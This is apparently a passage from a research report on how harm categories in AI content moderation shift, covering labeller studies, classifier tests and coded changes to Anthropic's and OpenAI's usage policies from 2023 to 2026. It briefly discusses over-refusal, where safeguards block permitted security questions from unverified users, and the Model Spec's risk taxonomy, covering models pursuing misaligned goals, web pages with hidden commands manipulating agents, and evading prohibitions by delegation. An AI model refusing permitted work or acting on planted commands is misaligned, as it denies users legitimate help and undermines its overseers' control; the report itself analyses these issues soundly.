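None of the experiments above used content labellers, so applying their results to labellers means extrapolating from students, online volunteers and fingerprint examiners. There are also good reasons to expect labellers to behave differently. The calibration sessions that OpenAI held for its labellers are a kind of feedback, and feedback in the laboratory made people apply categories more narrowly. Markov and colleagues also gave labellers prompts that their classifier scored as likely violations or was unsure about, rather than a random sample of traffic, so violations could stay common in the labelling queue while becoming rare among users.

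A company could test the prediction cheaply. It would hide the same borderline texts in the queue every few months, remove the labellers' names from old decisions so that nobody could copy them, and vary the share of blatant violations around the texts. If labellers flag the repeated texts more often when blatant violations are scarce, the effect is real in this setting. Lyu and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for radiologists, who would occasionally receive scans with known diagnoses and get immediate feedback. They warn that the extra scans add work and that nobody knew how effective occasional feedback would be. Borderline content poses a further difficulty because the "known" answer is only what the company has decided.

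### Whether a wider category seems less serious

People may take a harm category less seriously if it widens. Dakin, McGrath, Haslam and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, which reports five studies with 1,819 Americans. They taught participants about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through severe examples, marginal examples or a mixture. In all five, people who had learned from marginal examples saw the harm associated with the concept as less serious than people who had learned from severe ones.

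This is partly to be expected, since someone who has heard only about mild bullying can reasonably say that bullying is fairly mild. In a harder test, Dakin and colleagues mixed marginal cases with severe ones. They predicted that the marginal cases would reduce perceived seriousness by more than their share of the examples warranted, but the results did not consistently support this. The studies are therefore good evidence that milder examples make a category seem milder, but weak evidence that a few of them have a disproportionate effect. They also do not establish that people come to care less about a particular severe case when they see one.

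At an AI company, the risk is probably greatest where people see only a category's name. A manager who receives a count of "self-harm" flags, most of them about diets and exercise, could start to treat all of them as minor. Separate severity levels, such as those in Microsoft's classifier, would reduce this risk because the worst cases would be counted separately. Dilution also works against prevalence-induced concept change in one respect. When violations are rare, people are more likely to judge a borderline case to be a violation, but they may come to see a category full of borderline cases as less worth enforcing.

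### Models and the mix of cases

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. If a model judges each text in a separate request, it does not see the earlier texts, so their mix cannot affect its answer. The mix of texts can still matter when a company trains a model or asks it to judge many texts in one prompt.

Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into two categories. It saw 500 examples in which the categories were about equally common, then 500 in which one category made up only 10%. On a similarly unbalanced test set, it found only 61% of the rarer category, although 99% of the items it assigned to that category belonged there. Its boundary had moved in the opposite direction from that of the people in Levari's studies. The result resembles that of Lyu's volunteers with feedback, which makes sense because training gives a network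 the correct answers. The network had a single hidden unit, so it is a poor guide to what a large language model would do with a long list of texts. But it illustrates how a retrained classifier could narrow a category as violations became rarer, even while its human labellers were widening theirs.

### Whether models follow the criterion they are given

A company that writes a new definition needs its classifier to apply that definition rather than a general sense of what is harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by giving models three different criteria for the same text: offensive language on the surface, the writer's harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. A question about how to commit murder and avoid being caught violates the intent criterion but contains no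 instructions.

To get a correct label for each text under each criterion, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, approval of harm and procedural detail, and then turned the scores into labels with fixed rules. They compared these labels with the judgements of five people on 200 texts. Pairs of people agreed 70% of the time on surface language, 71% on intent and 83% on instructions. The majority view matched the computed labels 82%, 84% and 98% of the time, respectively.

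Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B on four moderation datasets. The models seemed competent when scored against the datasets' original labels, which combine several kinds of harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, their accuracy was 90 to 94%. They did much worse on texts that violated only one of the two criteria, intent or instructions. They judged both criteria correctly for only 6 to 17% of such texts on ToxicChat, and the best result on any dataset was 53%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse than that on ToxicChat because they often gave the same answer for both criteria. Llama, for example, flagged the murder question as containing instructions, and also flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid.

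Accuracy under a single criterion can also hide failures. Gemini was 92% accurate when judging intent in a set of online comments, but it caught only 25% of the comments with harmful intent. Most comments had no harmful intent, so a model could score well by rarely flagging anything. When judging surface language, however, the models flagged too many jokes, quotations and mild swear words.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about strictness. For instance, the fixed rules counted surface language as a violation if it scored above 2 out of 10, but the models were not shown that cut-off. Zhang and colleagues report that moderate changes to the cut-offs did not alter the main results. The human check was small, but people agreed with the labels for instructions so often that faulty labels are unlikely to explain the models' errors there. Newer models may make fewer errors.

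A company could therefore narrow its policy without narrowing what it blocks. For example, it might decide to block only usable instructions and allow questions that merely reveal bad intent, but its classifier might keep flagging those questions. A company that changes its definition needs to test the classifier on texts that the old and new versions of the definition treat differently.

### Longer definitions

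Another possible remedy is to write much more detailed definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco did this, calling each definition a constitution. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and threatening, sustained or coordinated behaviour. It also contains rulings on borderline cases, worked examples and an instruction about how readily to flag when in doubt. The labeller judges separately whether the user intends harm and whether the conversation contains harmful content.

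Cisco had previously defined harassment in a short public description, a workbook for human labellers and a classifier prompt. These contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work could be harassment. Berlin and Swanda had to choose an answer to each question and put it in the new document.

They first had three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) use the same constitutions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. The table shows the share of conversations on which each trio disagreed about the user's intent.

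| Category | Three people disagreed | Three models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The models' advantage was large only for non-violent crime, and much of that gap may come from piracy. The constitution counted piracy as a crime, but in about 100 cases similar to a question about downloading a film for free, three out of four annotators did not flag the request. Berlin and Swanda treat this as a failure to follow the document, which it was on their terms. The written definition was also wider than most annotators' own idea of crime, and the models applied the wider definition.

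Berlin and Swanda then compared models with one another on WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. When GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had only a paragraph defining harassment, they disagreed about harmful content in 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full constitution, they disagreed in 1.5. The largest proportional drop was between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus, whose disagreements over harassing intent fell 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The gains were generally smaller for hate speech, where a short definition already settled most cases.

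These figures overstate how much the models came to share a concept of harassment. By Cisco's estimate, only 8.8 in every 1,000 conversations involve harassment, so two models that never flagged anything would agree perfectly. The constitution required every element of the definition to be unambiguously present before a model flagged a conversation, and it excluded fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI. After these exclusions, some samples contained as few as 16 positive cases of harassment. Part of the gain in agreement probably came from narrowing the category, which may have been sensible but changed what counts as harassment.

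GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these disagreements and found that most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different passage of the same document. Common examples were role-play about real people and slurs in an educational discussion. In 93% of the disagreements between Opus and GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation, often because it reacted to a keyword and did not apply the exclusion that followed.

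### Classifiers that take the policy as input

Some newer classifiers receive the policy along with each text, so a company can change the boundary by editing the policy instead of relabelling and retraining. Berlin and Swanda also tested one of these, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Its disagreements with Opus over harassing content fell from 29.3 per 1,000 when it was given a paragraph to 1.9 when it was given the constitution, close to the results for much larger models. It did somewhat worse on harassing intent, at 2.8. For some combinations of category and definition, up to 4.8% of its answers were unusable because of incorrect formatting.

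This is encouraging for companies that want to run their own classifier, but it does not settle the doubts that Zhang and colleagues raised. Berlin and Swanda measured whether models agreed when given the same document, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model changed its answer when the criterion changed. A classifier could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and a company that often edits its policy needs one that does well on both.

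Other designs make strictness adjustable. Zhang and colleagues cite CoPE, a small model meant to follow whatever labelling policy it is given, and FlexGuard, which gives a continuous risk score so that users can choose how strict to be. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier built from 46 written constitutions with 2,940 subcategories. Its developers set a level of strictness for each kind of harm. Weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material get zero tolerance and little room for exceptions. Drugs and fraud have a broad range of permitted uses. The level for self-harm support and hate speech is meant for topics where context matters and false positives are a serious risk.

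Written levels of strictness are less precise than they look. Cisco's constitutions also contain such a setting, but Berlin and Swanda found that two models given the same setting resolved the same borderline case differently. The models started with different levels of suspicion toward the user, and a word such as "high" did not remove the difference. With a numerical threshold, equal scores at least lead to the same decision, although model updates can still shift the scores.

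### Whether a written definition holds a boundary still

A detailed definition keeps a category's boundary steadier as long as its wording and the model stay the same. It removes much of the variation between labellers, and a model that judges each conversation separately will not gradually widen the category when violations become rare. But Berlin and Swanda warn that the same model can label a borderline conversation differently on different runs, and they labelled each conversation only once.

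Replacing the model can also change which conversations count as harassment. Even with the full constitution, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed about harassing intent in 1 in every 1,000 conversations, or about one disagreement for every nine conversations that Cisco estimates involve harassment. A company that switched models would therefore treat some users differently, even if it kept the same constitution.

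Short rules leave more interpretation to the model. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that tells a model to recommend an expert when a user asks a medical question. The rule's writer may have meant requests for medical advice, but the model may apply it to any question about medicine. With the paper's software, policy writers define such concepts separately and check them against real examples. The software matched examples to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, so mistakes remained even when concepts were explicit.

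Whoever writes the definition gains much of the discretion that labellers lose. Cisco's first harassment constitution, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda tested it on HarmBench, it missed 65% of the harassing requests. Of the 26 it missed, 17 asked for made-up, defamatory claims about named politicians. Human annotators had unanimously called 23 of the 26 harassment. After several small revisions, the share missed fell to 48%, and the share of other requests wrongly flagged fell from 1.7% to 1.2%. The revisions were deliberate drift, moving some conversations into the category and others out of it. On these figures they were an improvement, but the people who approved each change were deciding what harassment meant.

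An AI model drafted the revisions, and a person accepted, changed or rejected them. The drafts came from conversations on which models disagreed, so the reviewer mainly considered borderline cases. If prevalence-induced concept change affects people who write definitions as well as those who apply them, it might appear in this kind of work. Lam and colleagues cite research showing that people's criteria for judging a model's output shift as they work. Reviewers could guard against this by rereading some blatant cases before each session, although that remedy is untested here.

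An advantage of concentrating the discretion in a document is that outsiders can compare two versions of it much more easily than they can reconstruct the habits of a hundred labellers. But this requires the company to publish both versions, and Cisco has kept its constitutions private because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples of attacks. It could still publish a list of changes with the dangerous examples removed.

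When someone edits a constitution in Cisco's system, the software regenerates the classifier's prompt, the labelling guidelines, the customer documentation and the test suite from the new text. This keeps them consistent, but if the edit is a mistake, a classifier that follows it will still pass the new tests. To detect the mistake, the company needs a set of conversations labelled before the edit.

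## What changed in the published usage policies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI keep old versions of their usage policies online, so outsiders can compare the wording, which they can't do with Cisco's private constitutions. Anthropic's series is more useful because the company has rewritten its rules several times. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026.

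### How to code a change

A coder splits each text into separate rules and matches them by subject, because rules often move between headings from one version to the next. For each matched pair, the coder tries to think of a request that only one version covers. If only the newer version covers it, the change is an expansion, and if only the older version does, it is a contraction. An expansion is vertical if the request is a milder case and horizontal if the harm, the people or the setting is new. If the coder cannot think of such a request, the change counts as rewording. Changes in how the company looks for violations or responds to them count as enforcement changes.

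Anthropic has narrowed its restrictions on violent fiction. In June 2024 it told users not to "promote, trivialize, or depict graphic violence", but by November 2026 it had replaced "depict" with "glorify". A gruesome battle scene in a novel that doesn't glorify violence would have broken the old rule but not the new one. Anthropic also dropped its ban on depicting child abuse, which gave novelists similar freedom to write about a beaten child. It still forbids sexualising minors, even in fiction.

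Older policies often cover in general terms what newer ones spell out. A news summary, *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), listed an explicit ban on help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons among the substantive changes of September 2025. But the June 2024 text already prohibited designing or producing weapons and "dangerous materials", so the change is a rewording, and a request for a nerve agent recipe would have violated both versions. When the old phrase is vaguer, two people could reasonably classify the change differently, so a formal study would have them code the texts separately and report how often they agreed.

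Anthropic's descriptions of its policy revisions are a poor guide to what changed. In a May 2024 addition to *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, the company said that year's new policy provided "greater clarity", although the policy extended a ban on political advocacy from businesses to everyone. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) promised "greater clarity and detail" for a revision that lifted most of the same ban. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules.

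The table codes selected changes, with the 6 June 2024 text as the starting point for 2024. Where the later text is from September 2025, the change could instead date from the 26 June 2024 revision, unless Anthropic announced it in 2025.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions on credit, hiring and housing | 2023: prohibited | June 2024: allowed with human review and disclosure | Contraction |
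| Sports betting | 2023: prohibited | June 2024: no mention | Contraction |
| Political advocacy | 2023: prohibited for businesses | June 2024: prohibited for everyone | Horizontal expansion |
| Political advocacy | June 2024: prohibited for any candidate or issue | 2025: prohibited if deceptive, disruptive or targeted | Contraction |
| Personalised campaign targeting | 2025: prohibited | 2026: no specific rule | Contraction |
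| Breaking into computers and networks | June 2024: two rules under privacy | 2025: a separate section | Mostly rewording |
| Fake accounts and fake news sites | 2025: rules in several sections | 2026: a single section, with some new cases | Rewording and horizontal expansion |
| Automated journalism | 2025: high-risk | 2026: not on the high-risk list | Contraction |
| Social scoring | June 2024: prohibited | 2026: prohibited without notice or consent | Contraction |
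| Hardware under Claude's control | 2025: no specific requirements | 2026: safety requirements for six kinds of action | Horizontal expansion |
| Cruelty toward models | 2025: no rule | 2026: prohibited if sustained and needless | Horizontal expansion |
| Sexually explicit content | June 2024: four rules | 2026: the same four rules | No change |
| Grounds for acting against a user | 2025: learning of a violation | 2026: suspecting one | Change of enforcement |

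A tally of these codes would mean little, since one row concerns sports betting and another concerns nearly all political advocacy.

### Why the number of headings misleads

Anthropic's universal prohibitions, which apply to every user, had 12 headings in June 2024. By Rijo's count, there were 14 in September 2025 and 15 in November 2026. The number of headings therefore rose by a quarter, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the policy's scope widened by the same amount.

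Most of the material under the three extra headings is old. In June 2024 a single heading covered both weapons and illegal goods, which now have separate headings. The network section, which Anthropic added in 2025, covers hacking and malware, but the company had prohibited unauthorised access to computer systems since at least 2023, first under fraud and then under privacy. In 2026 Anthropic added the third section, on deceptive campaigns. It acknowledged that it had already prohibited such campaigns in rules across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The 2023 text had a line against "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

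The reorganised policy also covers some new cases. In a vertical expansion, the current network rules prohibit even looking for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. The 2024 text concerned break-ins and damage, so someone who only examined a company's app for flaws could fairly argue that the rules allowed it. The section on deceptive campaigns also prohibits planting networks of misleading sites for search engines and AI systems to draw their answers from. Fake websites are old, but using them to influence chatbots puts them in a new setting, so this is horizontal expansion.

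The two additions that most clearly concern new kinds of harm cover cruelty toward models and physical actions by machines. Anthropic put the cruelty rule under an existing prohibition heading about psychological harm and the machine rules in a part of the policy outside the prohibitions.

Anthropic's policy also lists high-risk uses, which it allows on condition that a qualified person reviews the output and that those affected know AI was involved. The list grew from three areas in 2023 (legal, medical and financial advice) to seven in June 2024. Some of the additions relaxed earlier prohibitions. In 2023 Anthropic had prohibited businesses from automating decisions about people's credit, employment or housing, but moving these decisions to the high-risk list allowed them under the same conditions.

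The list now has 11 areas. Anthropic removed journalism and separated housing from employment, credit from finance, and access to healthcare from medical advice. It also added public benefits and legal status. Even legal status may not be new, because the 2024 list included "decisions with legal implications", and a decision on an asylum claim surely has those.

The list's coverage has also both narrowed and widened. In 2025 Anthropic announced that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses, which could arguably exclude a tool that ranks job applicants for an employer. The 2026 text names the screening and ranking of candidates, which would cover such a tool again. Anthropic also stopped requiring human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit, where the law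 permits. This exception is proportionate because a mistaken denial usually hurts an applicant more than a mistaken approval does.

### Political content widened, then narrowed twice

Political content has changed more than any other category in Anthropic's policies. In 2023 the company prohibited businesses from using its models for political advocacy, lobbying and targeted election campaigns. In June 2024 it extended the ban to individuals and specified that it covered advocacy for any "candidate, party, issue or position". It also prohibited communicating with officials to influence their policy decisions. A resident who asked Claude to draft a letter urging the city council to build a cycle lane would have broken the rules.

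Anthropic explained in 2025 that it had considered a blanket ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. Users had told the company that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic therefore narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting. This contraction is fairly well justified because Anthropic stated its reason and kept the rules against the most harmful uses, though it gave no figures for how much legitimate work the old ban had blocked.

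The November 2026 revision removed the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting", but press accounts conflict. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, wrote that the company was tightening its election policy, and Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, listed election targeting among the rules it had tightened. Rijo reported that the blanket ban was gone. The policy supports Rijo's account, because its section on democratic processes now has no rule on personalised targeting.

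Other rules still restrict some of the same conduct. A campaign could violate the surveillance rules if it decided what to send people by monitoring their online activity without their consent. Campaigns that send automated messages to voters at scale must not conceal that a machine produced them. But a campaign that uses its own list of supporters to tailor honest letters would probably now comply.

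The 2025 contraction also shows in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes a set of 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and half legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Refusing to write a candidate's speech followed the policy in June 2024 but counts as a mistake on this test. Anyone comparing refusal rates from the two periods would need to relabel the requests first.

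The share of users affected is probably small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that violated the election rules. If that share refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic published the analysis in October, when the 2025 rules were still in force. Political consultants who personalise messages in bulk would more likely build software on Claude than type requests into the consumer app, so app usage is weak evidence of how much the end of the targeting ban matters.

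### Surveillance and policing moved in both directions

Goa also reported that Anthropic had tightened its rules on surveillance, and it did tighten several of them. The company now prohibits unmasking anonymous people to harass or harm them, and building tools for the kinds of surveillance it bans. Its rule against tracking people without their consent specifically mentions their online activities and associations, and also covers analyzing data already collected.

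Other rules under the same heading have loosened since June 2024. Anthropic used to prohibit scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. It now prohibits this only when those people have not been notified or have not consented. It also used to prohibit systems that infer people's emotions, but now makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. A hospital could now build a tool to detect distress in patients who cannot speak, which the older rule would have prohibited.

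Changes to the rules on police work are harder to code. The 2023 text prohibited all law enforcement applications, except that US organisations could carry out office tasks and certain kinds of data analysis, such as locating missing persons. The June 2024 text dropped the restriction to the United States. In 2025 Anthropic replaced the language about exceptions, which some readers had found confusing, and stated that it had not changed what was allowed. The current policy instead lists prohibited uses, including any suggestion about whom to investigate or arrest, and adds a general ban on applications that impair people's liberty or rights. The new wording may have practical effects even if Anthropic intended none, because a harmless use that appears on neither the old list of exceptions nor the new list of prohibitions, such as drafting a road safety leaflet, has arguably gone from forbidden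 to allowed.

Commercial rules became less specific too. In June 2024 Anthropic named multi-level marketing and payday loans among the practices it prohibited or restricted. The current text refers to pyramid schemes and predatory lending, so a lawful direct-sales company now has a better case that the policy allows its use. The 2024 text also prohibited marketing weapons, while the 2026 text prohibits selling them illegally. That change would help a licensed gun shop that wanted advertising copy, though Anthropic has also added rules on targeting software and armed drones.

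### Machines that can hurt people

Anthropic's rules for connected hardware are the clearest response to a new capability. They apply to equipment that acts on Claude's output without a person approving each action and that could move through shared space, apply dangerous force, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes.

In these cases, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that a faulty instruction from the model cannot override them. A household device is exempt if it stays within the manufacturer's limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort. A robot is also exempt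 if a qualified person checks its commands in advance.

This is horizontal expansion, because earlier versions mainly covered text, decisions and computer systems. Anthropic said it made the 2026 revision partly because Claude was working more independently, and the rules appeared as models began to control equipment. Many of the other expansions since 2024, including those on surveillance tools and weapons software, also cover what people can build or do with a model. The clearest contractions are in the rules on political writing, violent writing and journalism. A general rise in sensitivity to harm should have widened the rules on writing too, so the pattern better fits the theory that technology drives expansion.

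### Cruelty toward models

Anthropic extended the policy to a new kind of victim, Claude, by prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". In its announcement, which Goa quotes, Anthropic limited the rule to extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose and exempted ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research. The policy itself includes none of these exemptions, so a customer who reads only the policy has to infer them from "sustained and needless".

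Anthropic changed how Claude handles abuse well before it changed its written policy. In August 2025, the company gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed. Claude does not use this ability when someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. The written rule against sustained, needless abuse of AI models followed 15 months later, in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

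Whether the expansion is warranted depends on whether the models can be harmed, which nobody has established. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is still examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a 15 to 20% probability that it is conscious, and the researcher Kyle Fish put the figure at 15% in 2025. A model's estimate is weak evidence, because training shapes its statements about itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

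With so little evidence of harm, the case for the rule is that ending an abusive conversation takes little from the user and that Anthropic could easily withdraw the rule. The policy also allows Anthropic to suspend accounts, which is a much more severe response. Goa notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders cannot check whether it does so only in extreme cases.

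### Suspicion, blocks and verified users

Anthropic has also changed when it may act against a user. In 2023 it reserved the right to act if it "discover[ed]" a violation, and from June 2024 if it "learn[ed]" of one. Since November 2026 it has needed only to "suspect that you may have violated" the policy. Rijo notes that the new text also adds two milder responses, a limit on access and a warning. Anthropic had listed warnings in 2023, so that change restores an earlier option.

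This is a significant change on paper, because Anthropic's policy now allows the company to cut off a customer who has broken no rule. It may make little difference in practice, because a classifier yields only a probability, so a company that relies on classifiers must often act on suspicion whatever its policy. The number of suspensions and the share that Anthropic reversed on appeal would show whether enforcement had become stricter.

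The wording about blocked outputs changed at the same time. The 2025 policy, as Rijo quotes it, allowed Anthropic to block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy". The new version drops that condition, so Anthropic now acknowledges that its safeguards block some requests that its policy permits.

For some of these blocked requests, customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Those who meet the criteria may get access with adjusted safeguards, but the prohibitions stay the same. The policy already permits anyone to do security research on their own systems or with the owner's authorisation, so approval removes an obstacle to permitted work.

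Verification gives the company information about the user that the request itself does not contain, which can change whether a classifier blocks the request. Suppose that 3% of people who ask how a certain software flaw works intend to exploit it illegally. A classifier that blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of being prohibited will block the question. If only 0.2% of approved security professionals intend to exploit the flaw illegally, the same threshold lets their question through.

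The boundary then depends on who asks. The policy permits both a security firm and a hobbyist to ask the same question about their own equipment, but if only the firm has approval, only the firm gets an answer. For the hobbyist this is over-refusal, even if Anthropic considers it a reasonable tradeoff for stopping attackers. How many people are refused this way depends on the eligibility criteria and how easily someone without an employer can meet them. Approval also creates a risk, because an attacker who takes over an approved account gets its weaker safeguards.

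Permissions of this kind predate the two programmes. The June 2024 text already let users bypass safeguards for an "authorized use-case approved by Anthropic" and provided for special contracts with governments. But formal programmes could make such permissions much more common, and anyone who tests refusals now has to specify what kind of user the test represents.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's latest revision, published on 21 October 2026, replaced the version of 29 October 2025. It is mostly about who may supply OpenAI's models and on what conditions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), services that give other people direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval. These include AI gateways and model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. An approved service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's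 standards, examine suspected misuse and address concerns. An app that only uses a model within its own features does not need approval, but the other rules still apply to it.

The approval rule changes enforcement without adding a harm category. It could still change what users encounter, because someone who could reach a model through a lightly supervised gateway may now meet the same safeguards as everyone else. EconoTimes lists further changes to the rules on protections for children and teenagers, human review in high-stakes settings, the use of OpenAI's models to train other models, and government work. The rule on self-harm stayed the same.

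OpenAI describes its usage policies as only one of the ways it sets expectations, so a comparison of usage policies alone can miss rules published elsewhere. Its detailed rules on elections, for example, are in a help article, *Political campaigning restrictions*. The article prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. It also bars campaigns from using OpenAI's tools to decide which voter should receive which message, or to build chatbots that talk to voters. OpenAI therefore still prohibits much of the personalised targeting that Anthropic no longer bans outright. The two companies faced the same midterm elections with similar technology but set different rules, which is hard to explain by either technology or a shared change in moral attitudes.

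OpenAI also revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The document's short taxonomy sorts risks by where a failure starts rather than by category of harm. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions.

| Old sources of risk | New sources of risk |
|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| Execution errors | Failures originating with GPT |
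| Harmful instructions | Harmful user or developer instructions |
| Harmful instructions | Third-party manipulation |

Both versions have three sources of risk, but OpenAI merged two of the old ones and split the other. It now groups an agent that deletes the wrong file by accident with one that pursues a goal of its own, and it separates web pages with hidden commands for the agent from users who ask for something harmful. Mowshowitz would have preferred four classes, to keep misaligned goals apart from simple errors. The revision reclassifies risks without obviously covering more or fewer of them. The unchanged count doesn't reflect this, and Anthropic's rising count overstated how much its policy had changed.

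Mowshowitz found that the red lines, the document's most basic limits, had not changed. The clearest loosening concerns side effects, such as when an agent tidying a folder removes files another program needs. OpenAI moved the principle that models should control and communicate side effects from root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to user level, where users can. This apparent contraction may have little effect. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus that users could already do enough to make the change immaterial. OpenAI also added a note that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which closes a loophole more than it adds a harm category.

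### Rules and reasons outside the policy text

Help articles can add to a policy without appearing in its version history. Anthropic published one, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, alongside its 2025 revision to explain how the policy applies to agents. An archived copy prohibits using agents to mass-report people or content through abuse reporting systems. No rule in the current policy specifically mentions this, although the general rules on harassment or on circumventing other platforms' terms might cover it. Anthropic described the article as supplementary guidance with examples, not a replacement for the policy. A coder who omitted the article would miss an explicit restriction, but counting that restriction as a new prohibition might overstate the change.

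Companies make other changes outside the usage policy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give teenagers narrower answers about weapons. OpenAI had published its new usage policy nine days earlier. Companies usually change labelling instructions and classifier thresholds without any public record.

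It is also difficult to tell from a rule's wording why it changed. Anthropic attributed its 2025 revision to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities, but for most individual rules it did not say which of these had mattered. The reasons for the 2026 section on deceptive campaigns are better documented. Anthropic linked it to cases in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Those cases are evidence of a real harm that readers can weigh against the new rules, but they do not rule out other motives, such as pressure from governments or a wish to protect Anthropic's reputation before an election. A researcher would need internal documents or testimony from the people who wrote the policy to investigate those motives.

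## How the category lists of classifiers and benchmarks differ

Classifiers and safety benchmarks usually have their own category lists, separate from any usage policy. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares 17 published lists, including Anthropic's usage policy. The shortest have 4 categories, and the longest, from the child-safety benchmark KORA, has 26. Thirteen of the lists have a category for hateful content, and 12 have one for sexual content. Categories for violence and self-harm are also common.

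Lists may use the same heading for different content. Google's ShieldGemma classifier defines hate speech as content that targets, dehumanises or vilifies people over protected characteristics such as race. The safety filters on Google's Gemini models use the same heading for content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". A rude remark about somebody's driving would be hate speech under the second definition but not the first.

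### What the definitions describe

Egal and Taskin asked whether each category's definition describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's own situation. They could not classify 30 of the 174 categories, mostly because two lists gave names without definitions. Of the rest, 104 describe output, 25 intent and 15 the user's situation. In 10 of those 15, the AI system causes the harm, as when a child becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Only one, OpenAI's category for stated intent to self-harm, concerns harm that users might do to themselves.

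No category covers a user who reports that somebody else is hurting them. Child abuse appears in several lists, but as something a model must not describe or assist. To see how chatbots handle such reports, Egal and Taskin wrote five conversations and tried each on six chatbots. None of the 30 responses asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. In one conversation, a child who wants help with photosynthesis homework mentions staying outside until one in the morning because her mother's boyfriend was "in a mood again". Most of the chatbots offered brief sympathy and went back to the homework. But all six recognised the abuse when a child described a friend's father pulling her hair and asked how to keep their conversations secret.

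The lists do lack this category, but these tests are weak evidence that its absence caused the poor responses. Egal and Taskin had no chatbot with such a category for comparison, and companies train models to do many things that no classifier list mentions. Adding the category to a classifier could also do harm. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks, and one that blocks whatever it flags would cut off a child who was asking for help. Egal and Taskin acknowledge both problems and propose using the category to test models, not to build a detector.

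Some of Egal and Taskin's codes depend on how a list is worded. All 14 headings in Anthropic's policy count as intent, because each prohibits something users might do. NVIDIA's Aegis list includes expressions of self-harm intent in its general self-harm category, which Egal and Taskin coded as output. OpenAI has a separate category for such expressions, which they coded as the user's situation. The codes also do not measure how broad a category is, so they cannot show whether the lists are expanding.

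### Eleven categories from older lists

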